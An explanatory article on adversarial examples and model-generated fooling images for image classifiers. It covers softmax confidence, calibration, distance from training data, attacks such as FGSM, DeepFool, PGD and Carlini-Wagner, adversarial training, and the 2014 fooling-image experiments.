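# Adversarial examples and synthetic inputs made from a model alone: distance from the training data, confidence, and what each shows about reliability

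## The two kinds of input, and what distance and confidence mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled pictures called the training data. They do well on new pictures that resemble the training data. But someone with access to a network's internals can use two methods to make pictures that it classifies wrongly with near-total confidence. The first is to change an existing picture slightly, which produces an adversarial example, such as the well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. The second is to start from noise or a blank canvas and build a picture using only the network as a guide. This produces a synthetic input, such as the "fooling images" of 2014, which mean nothing to people but which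 a network confidently sorts into everyday classes.

Both kinds of input matter when judging how far a user can rely on a classifier that reports 99.99% confidence. They are also easy to describe imprecisely, because "confident" and "far from the training data" each have several meanings.

### From pixels to probabilities

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

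$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network knows three classes, cat, dog and truck, and gives some picture the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, their sum is 58.3, and the probabilities come out at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's answer is "cat". Its confidence is the probability of that top class, 0.936. (Some experiments report the probability of a class chosen in advance, the target class, instead.)

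The probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, because the formula divides each exponential by the total. If the next picture is a teapot, which gives none of the three classes much support, the logits might be −2, −5 and −6. Every logit is six lower than before, but the gaps between them are the same, so the probabilities are too, and "cat" again gets 0.936. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*, a paper on protecting classifiers against copying, that only the differences between logits matter. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have been one sign that none of the classes fits.

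Confidence can also rise without new evidence for the winning class. If the cat logit stays at 4 while the other two fall to −5 and −6, the confidence goes from 0.936 to 0.9998. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suggest that many fooling images get part of their high scores from low logits for the other classes, which shrink the softmax denominator.

A network can still have low confidence on a teapot. Three equal logits would give each class one third, and a user could then reject any picture whose top probability is low. Bendale and Boult tried such a threshold and found that it helps somewhat but is weak, since only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to give unknown inputs low probabilities. It relies on what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls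 the closed set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as though no other classes existed. Bendale and Boult's remedy, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a layer that can assign probability to an extra "unknown" class.

### Altered inputs and inputs built from nothing

The network assigns the class $f(x)$ to a picture $x$. An adversarial example is a picture $x + \delta$, where $x$ is an existing example, $\delta$ is a deliberately chosen change called the perturbation, and $f(x + \delta)$ is wrong. The perturbation has to be small: $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the perturbation, measured by a norm, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

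A synthetic input has no original example $x$ to stay close to, so it has no perturbation budget. Its maker starts with something that belongs to no class, such as random noise or a uniform grey image, and changes it step by step until the network assigns it to the desired class. If people cannot recognise the result but the network is highly confident about it, it is called a fooling image, a rubbish class example or a distal adversarial. Some synthetic inputs do look like their class, so not every synthetic input is a fooling image.

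Usage in the literature varies. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow defines adversarial examples as real examples with slight modifications, and rubbish class examples as inputs that should not belong to any class. He also calls adversarial examples "synthetic", in the broad sense that somebody constructed them. He defines adversarial examples by how they are made, but rubbish class examples by what they show. Sorting both kinds by how they are made is cleaner, though it leaves one awkward case.

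That case is the universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that changes the network's answer on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, compute one from a set of pictures, 10,000 in their main experiment. Their algorithm starts with $\delta = 0$ and goes through the set. Whenever the current $\delta$ fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then brings the total back within the budget. An attacker can then add the same $\delta$ to any new picture without further computation.

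*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) goes further and uses no pictures in the optimisation, although a small held-out set may help to decide when to stop. The method starts from random noise, feeds the noise itself to the network, and adjusts it to increase the average activity in all the convolutional layers (the layers that pick out visual features) at once. After each step, it clips every value to between −10 and +10. This procedure is nearly the same as the one for making a synthetic input.

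There is evidence that networks process a universal perturbation as an image in its own right. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a network a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and correlated the resulting logits. For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those of the photograph. When a perturbation was tailored to one photograph, the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, and the perturbation had its effect only in combination with that photograph.

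Whether something is an adversarial example or a synthetic input depends on everything the classifier receives. Mopuri and Garg's $\delta$, which is made from the model alone, can produce either. If $\delta$ is added to a photograph and the network now misclassifies the result, that result is an adversarial example, in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 10. If the network receives $\delta$ by itself, $\delta$ is a synthetic input.

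### Three measures of distance

Training pictures are a sample from a larger population, the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one this distribution would almost never produce. Nearly all possible arrays of pixel values are out-of-distribution, since most look like static. Researchers often describe natural pictures as lying on a data manifold, a thin, low-dimensional region in the space of all arrays. They measure how far an input lies from the data using pixel distance, probability under a model of the data, or feature distance.

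An input's pixel distance is its distance to the nearest training picture, compared value by value. It depends on the norm used to measure the difference $\delta$ between two pictures. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limit changes to 10 in the max norm or 2,000 in L2. Their pictures' own norms average about 250 and 50,000, so either limit is about 4% of a typical picture's norm. But the two limits allow different changes. Raising all 150,528 values of a picture by 10 meets the max-norm limit but comes to about 3,880 in L2, nearly twice the L2 limit. Changing one value by 200 gives 20 times the max-norm limit but a tenth of the L2 limit.

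The attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how far an adversarial example can be from the picture it was made from. That picture is often a test picture, and may itself be some distance from every training picture. The alteration can add at most $\varepsilon$ to that distance when both are measured in the same norm, so an adversarial example is about as close to the training data, in pixels, as the original picture. Synthetic inputs have no such guaranteed limit on their distance from the training data.

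The next measure uses a model of the data itself, which estimates how probable each possible picture is. The score is $-\log P(x)$, so a high score marks an unusual input. Valdenegro-Toro describes this as the best method in theory, but in practice such a model is hard to fit, and the scores of ordinary pictures often overlap with those of pictures unlike the training data. Following Ren and colleagues (2019), he attributes the overlap to background statistics, meaning that the score may reflect the general make-up of a picture more than the object in it.

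Feature distance moves the comparison inside the classifier. Bendale and Boult take the scores that the network computes just before softmax and average them, class by class, over the training pictures that it classified correctly. They then measure how far a new input's scores lie from the average of the class it resembles most. A common refinement is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

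where $h$ is the input's internal representation, $\mu$ the class average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training data hardly vary.

The three measures can disagree because they compare different things. If you shift a photograph of a picket fence sideways by the width of one slat, many pixel values change drastically, but it is still an ordinary photograph of a fence, and a good network's features should barely change. An adversarial example hardly changes the pixels, but it must change the scores before softmax, or the network's answer would stay the same. This is why Bendale and Boult want to measure distance in feature space. An image of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network classifies it as a scuba diver should lie far from the typical scuba diver image in that space, because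 the attack raises the scuba diver score without reproducing the usual pattern of the other scores.

They concede that the argument fails for neighbouring classes. A hammerhead altered to pass for a great white shark would go undetected, because the two already have similar patterns. They also left adversarial images out of their experiments, reasoning that the outcome would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose. Another difficulty is that feature distance comes from the same network the attacker is manipulating, so an attacker who can change the answer may also be able to change the distance.

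### Confidence, calibration and correctness

Confidence is a number that the network computes for a single input. Correctness is whether the answer is right, and it takes a true label to settle that. Calibration connects the two over many inputs. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

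$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If one group has 600 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other has 400 predictions with both at 0.70, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

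A network can change in one of these respects without changing in another. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all logits by a constant before softmax. With a constant of 2, the cat picture's logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The answer is still "cat", and accuracy over any set of pictures doesn't change. Valdenegro-Toro gives the degenerate case of a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

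Calibration is also defined over a particular distribution of pictures and labels, so a model that is well calibrated on photographs may be poorly calibrated on inputs from another distribution. Any confident answer to a fooling image is a mistake, because the image has no correct class.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer network was more accurate than a small older one, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If "cat" is correct, the loss is 0.066 at a confidence of 0.936 and 0.0002 at 0.9998. A network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can therefore still lower the loss by becoming more confident.

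*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that in some newer model families, calibration worsens only slowly as the inputs move away from the training distribution. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend to be underconfident on ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of these models, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.094.

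Ullah and Khojasteh measured the confidence of three classifier networks on ordinary pictures from standard test sets. In the table, the lead is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

| Collection | Classes | Median top probability | Median lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.99999 | 14.4 | 92.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 8.3 | 80.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 5.5 | 71.23% |

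On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network classifies more than half of the ordinary test photographs with confidence above 99.999%. If it classified a synthetic input with 99.99% confidence, that would be lower than its confidence on more than half of the test photographs, so 99.99% confidence doesn't mark an input as special. Reaching it takes a lead of only a little over 9 in the logits when all classes but the top two have negligible probability.

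The medians show what confidence is normal for these networks, but they cannot show overconfidence by themselves, because the wrong answers might all fall in the less confident half. Ullah and Khojasteh regard the networks as overconfident and attribute this to model quality, noting that the Tiny-ImageNet network is more confident than the CIFAR-100 one even though it has twice as many classes. As a general rule, that explanation conflicts with *Beyond Overconfidence*, where the more accurate models tended to be underconfident. It is safer to compare any confidence reported for an unusual input with the same network's confidence on ordinary ones.

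### Telling outsiders from insiders

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution. A detector computes a score for each input, such as one of the distances above or one minus the confidence, and flags the input if its score passes a threshold. To evaluate a score without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two out-of-distribution inputs score 3 and 5, the out-of-distribution input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for in-distribution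 inputs.

A score with a high AUROC can still fail on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The score was entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still classified some of the clothes as digits with very little uncertainty, though nobody had designed those pictures to fool it.

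## Small changes to real images: the panda experiment and the attacks that followed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples for image classifiers. They treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given a picture $x$ and a wrong class $l$, find the nearest valid picture $x'$ that the network assigns to $l$:

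$$\text{minimise } \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x') = l \text{ and } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The condition $f(x') = l$ is awkward for an optimiser, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of which direction to move in. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth penalty. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the new problem is

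$$\text{minimise } c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x') \quad \text{subject to } x' \in [0,1]^n$$

where $\text{loss}_l(x')$ is small when the network gives class $l$ a high probability. The constant $c$ is the price of distance. If it is too high, the solution stays next to $x$ and keeps the old label. If it is too low, the label changes but the picture changes more than it has to. The attack solves the problem for many values of $c$ and keeps the closest picture that fools the network. The solver is box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method that keeps every pixel value within its permitted range.

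People could not tell the altered ImageNet images from the originals. Other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data, often misclassified the same altered images. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would almost never hit.

### One step along the gradient

On that view, deep networks are vulnerable because the functions they compute are highly nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks are too linear. Their argument also leads to the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation than earlier attacks.

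Let $J(x, y)$ be the training loss for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker wants this loss to be high and may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. For a small change $\eta$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x + \eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

where $g_i$, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value $i$. Each term of the sum involves a single pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = +\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, $\eta_i = -\varepsilon$. In both cases the term becomes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Written for all pixels at once,

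$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, an operation that ordinary training performs at every step.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassifies 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the altered ones when $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

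An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a linear model for recognising gibbons multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture by a weight, adds the results to get a logit $z$, and reports the probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each value by $\varepsilon = 0.007$. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, each change adds 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007 to the logit, and together they add about 10.5. A picture that starts with a gibbon probability of 0.7% has a logit of −4.95. The attack raises the logit to about 5.6 and the probability to 99.6%.

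If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical net shift is 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03, which raises the gibbon probability from 0.70% to 0.72%. Both changes alter each pixel by the same amount and differ only in whether their signs match those of the weights. This is why adding random noise to a picture is a poor test for adversarial examples.

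The effect of the aligned change on the logit also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while its max norm stays at $\varepsilon$. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and the same weights and $\varepsilon$, even the aligned change would shift the logit by only 0.055.

### What the attack did to ordinary models

The panda experiment applied the method to GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Goodfellow gives the confidence as 60% for "panda" before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after it. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would have rejected the correct answer and accepted the wrong one.

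The attacker changed the network's 32-bit inputs by too little to alter the published 8-bit image. Adversarial examples can also survive rounding to whole pixel values. Carlini and Wagner rounded theirs before counting successes, and could still give an ImageNet picture any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method on whole test sets:

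| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Softmax regression, a single linear layer followed by softmax, has none of the nonlinearity of a deep network and does worst. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the range from black to white, far larger than the panda's, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

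Unlike the other models, the RBF (radial basis function) network gives a class a high probability only when the input is near a learned centre. It still gets more than half of the altered digits wrong, but its confidence is nearly always very low when it does. Its mean confidence on these wrong answers is 1.2%, so at most 4% of them can have a confidence above 30%. Its mean confidence on clean digits is 60.6%. A softmax over ten classes could not produce a mean as low as 1.2%, because its largest probability is always at least 10%. Adversarial examples therefore don't always produce high confidence. In these tests, high confidence came from models whose scores keep rising as the input moves in a favourable direction. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep ones, those that resisted the attack could not fit their training data well.

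### The attacker chooses the confidence

The 99% in the panda experiment is partly a matter of how far the attacker decided to go. In the gibbon model, the same direction of change gives very different confidences:

| ε | Logit | Probability of "gibbon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.95 | 0.7% |
| 0.0033 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 2.57 | 92.9% |
| 0.007 | 5.58 | 99.6% |
| 0.010 | 10.10 | 99.996% |

The row at 50% is the decision boundary, where the answer switches. Some attacks look for the boundary and stop there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed theirs to find the smallest change that alters the answer at all. DeepFool pretends that the network is linear around the current picture. For every other class $k$ it estimates the distance to the boundary as

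$$\frac{|f_k - f_{\text{now}}|}{\|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_{\text{now}}\|_2}$$

the gap between the two class scores divided by how fast that gap can close. It steps to the nearest boundary, recomputes everything, and repeats until the answer changes. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary itself, the method finally enlarges the whole change by 2% to get across.

On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool change was 0.19% of the picture's L2 norm. For the fast gradient sign method, the average was 4.7%, about 25 times as much, with $\varepsilon$ set just large enough to fool the network on 90% of pictures. For one CIFAR-10 network, generating one adversarial example took 0.18 seconds with the fast gradient sign method, 1.1 seconds with DeepFool and more than 50 seconds with L-BFGS.

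At a boundary, two classes tie for the top probability, so neither can have more than 50%. A DeepFool example lies just past the boundary. In the gibbon model, a 2% overshoot gives a confidence of 52.5%. The picture is still an adversarial example, but the network classifies it with low confidence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has a different goal, the highest loss that the budget allows. It repeats the gradient sign step with a small step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, moves the picture back inside the budget if it has strayed:

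$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid range. After crossing the decision boundary, the method continues further into the wrong class for as long as the loss keeps rising.

Recomputing the gradient makes a large difference when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested this on Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with randomly chosen target classes. A single gradient sign step produced the target class for 2% of pictures. An iterated version, close to PGD, succeeded for 99%, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

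Carlini and Wagner's own attack makes the confidence an explicit setting. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and the $z_i$ are the logits of the altered picture. The second term falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival and then overtakes it. Once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$, the term stops falling and the attack gains nothing by going further. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack ends at the boundary, as DeepFool does. With ten classes, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94.3%, and a lead of 20 guarantees more than 99.99999%.

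The attacker can also choose the starting image. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack from an all-black image and an all-white one, and produced images that the model classified as every digit, although none of them looked like digits. The model already classified the unchanged black image as a 1 and the unchanged white image as an 8. Code written to make adversarial examples can therefore make synthetic inputs if it starts from a blank image instead of a real one.

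A network's confidence is a poor guide to its resistance to attack, as a defence from the same period shows. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, with all logits divided by a large constant, and removes the constant when the network is used. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, this raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. The network became so confident that the probabilities of the other classes often rounded to zero, and so did the gradients that earlier attacks relied on. The defence had seemed to cut the success rate of those attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the logits instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every picture they tried.

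### Why an example made for one model fools another

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so an attacker without access to the target network's internals can train a substitute for the same task, create adversarial examples for it, and use them on the target.

The margin also affects whether an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples for one, and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with the margin $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Reaching that rate against a distilled network took a margin of 40. An example that barely crosses one network's boundary can easily fall short of another's, because the two boundaries lie in slightly different places. An example farther past the first boundary is more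 likely to cross both.

To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues propose that the wrong answers fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets, which two networks would have no reason to share. In their account, the change only has to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients point in similar directions. They tested this by passing the digits that fooled a maxout network to the two simpler models from the table. When both models were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The higher agreement for softmax regression fits their account, because that model is purely linear. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Later work added that networks learn the same predictive but fragile "non-robust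 features".

Averaging several networks gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined their answers. The combined networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member.

### Are networks really that linear?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linear explanation. Most modern image networks are made of exactly linear pieces that meet at boundaries where a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every boundary along the straight line between two images. If a network were linear around an image, the line from that image to its fast gradient sign version would cross no boundaries.

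The line crossed many linear pieces, and it tended to cross more than a line in a random direction did. In one comparison by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, though about a quarter of the lines crossed no more pieces than the random ones. They then tested a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the pieces are numerous but have nearly the same slope. They compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients further along the line and found an average error of more than 250%.

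This refutes the claim that a picture and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece, or on pieces with nearly the same gradient. Its effect on the broader idea that many small changes add up is less clear. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight path from a picture to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible because a gradient has one component for every pixel, and most of these can change a great deal while the slope along a single path stays fairly steady. The paths also differed, since Carlini and Wagner's led to examples their own attack had found, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's followed the direction of a single gradient step.

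Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. These networks are more linear yet harder to fool, so too much linearity doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In the gibbon model, the attack shifts the logit by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a perfectly linear model with small weights would resist it well. This suggests that models are vulnerable when many pixels share a steep slope, which can happen whether a network has few linear pieces or many.

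### Do the altered pictures leave the data manifold?

An adversarial example is built to be close to its original in pixel distance, but it may still lie outside the thin region that contains natural pictures. The attack picks a direction only because the loss rises that way, and in a space of 150,528 dimensions such a direction is unlikely to run along that region. Goodfellow and colleagues describe networks as correct only on a thin manifold around the data, with adversarial examples and rubbish inputs filling most of the space beyond it. They also extend the linear argument to explain high confidence on random noise.

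In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They used several image sets, including one they generated from letters so that they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but the researchers also found misclassified pictures on it by adjusting the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. These on-manifold examples behaved like ordinary test errors, in that networks that generalised better had fewer of them. Better generalisation did not bring the same protection against ordinary adversarial examples.

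In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used data whose manifold was known exactly. The points lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the task was to tell which sphere a point came from. A trained network made no mistakes on millions of random points, but a search confined to the sphere still found errors close to typical points. They proved that such errors are unavoidable if a classifier gets a small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, and that the distance from a typical point to the nearest error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Spheres are much simpler than photographs, so the theorem may not hold for natural pictures. But it shows that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, even though ordinary attacks usually leave it.

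### Adversarial training and the state of defences in 2026

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data and replaces them as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean picture and the loss on its fast gradient sign version. For the MNIST maxout network, the error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on clean digits also fell slightly. When they instead trained with a random $\pm\varepsilon$ added to every pixel, the error rate on fast gradient sign examples was still 86.2%, as one would expect if random signs mostly cancel. The adversarially trained network remained overconfident, with a mean confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it got wrong.

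A network trained against one weak attack may still fall to a stronger one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) therefore defines the goal by the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the trainer's is the outer minimum over the network's parameters $\theta$. In practice, training finds a $\delta$ that gives a high loss on each picture, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered picture. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies using this step to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst $\delta$ changes along with $\theta$. The theorem applies if the loss function is continuously differentiable and $\delta$ really is the worst case.

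RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended networks under a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists the most robust network on each of its tracks as of July 2026:

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
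| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 turns even the best defended network's answer from right to wrong on 18% of the test pictures. This figure is a lower bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. The benchmark ignores the network's confidence. It also checks only pictures within that pixel limit of a test picture, so a high score is no evidence about inputs that start from noise.

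All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to a network after adversarial training. It measures the mean of each internal feature over the training data and blocks small deviations from that mean, so an attacker has fewer small effects to combine.

Defended networks are still less accurate than undefended ones on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compares the defended ImageNet networks with undefended networks of the same architecture and finds the defended ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best undefended one. No network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so the best scores are about two years old. This may be because progress has stalled, or only because no one has submitted new entries.

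## Images built from nothing: the 2014 fooling-image experiment and its 2025 repetition

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that an attack designed to alter photographs can also start from a black image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already built images without starting from a photograph in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They had hoped the images would be recognisable, so that searching for a high "starfish" probability would produce something like a starfish. Most of the images were unrecognisable, yet the networks classified many of them with near-certainty.

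The 2014 experiment used two networks. LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, misclassifies 0.94% of ordinary test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, misclassifies 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

### Three ways to build a fooling image

Two of the methods use evolution, which needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps one champion per class, the image with the highest probability for that class so far. It then repeats three steps:

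1. Pick a champion at random and make a copy with random changes.
2. Run the network on the copy and read off the probability of every class.
3. Replace the champion of any class for which the copy scores higher.

The best image found for one class can therefore be the ancestor of the best image for another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that this shared search finds better images for each class than separate searches do. Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time, so sharing mainly saves computation.

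The random changes depend on how the algorithm stores an image. The raw-pixel version stores a separate grey level for each of the 784 pixels of a digit, or a separate hue, saturation and brightness for each of the 65,536 pixels of an ImageNet-sized picture. All values start out random. Each has a 10% chance of changing when the image is copied, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

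In the pattern version, the algorithm stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a pixel's position $(x, y)$ and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve). A Gaussian of $x$ produces left-right symmetry, and a sine of $y$ makes the pattern repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's connections, weights and functions, so a single mutation can alter the entire picture. CPPNs can produce recognisable images. On the website PicBreeder, where visitors choose which images survive, people have used them to evolve images that AlexNet often labels much as their makers did.

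Gradient ascent, the third method, does need the network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of the ImageNet pictures plus a little random noise. They changed the pixels step by step along the gradient of the target class's probability until the confidence reached 99.99%.

### How confident the networks were

On MNIST, raw-pixel evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit class, an image classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% for both raw pixels and patterns.

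AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of raw-pixel evolution, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Evolving patterns instead gave a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% for the 20 classes that Nguyen and colleagues show. When they also shrank the image slightly towards the average picture at each step, the results became more recognisable and the mean confidence fell to 98.6%.

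Raw-pixel evolution and gradient ascent can both set any pixel to any value, so both could in principle have produced the images that scored 99.99% confidence. The gap in their scores must therefore come from how they search. A low score in such an experiment may only mean that the search stopped too early.

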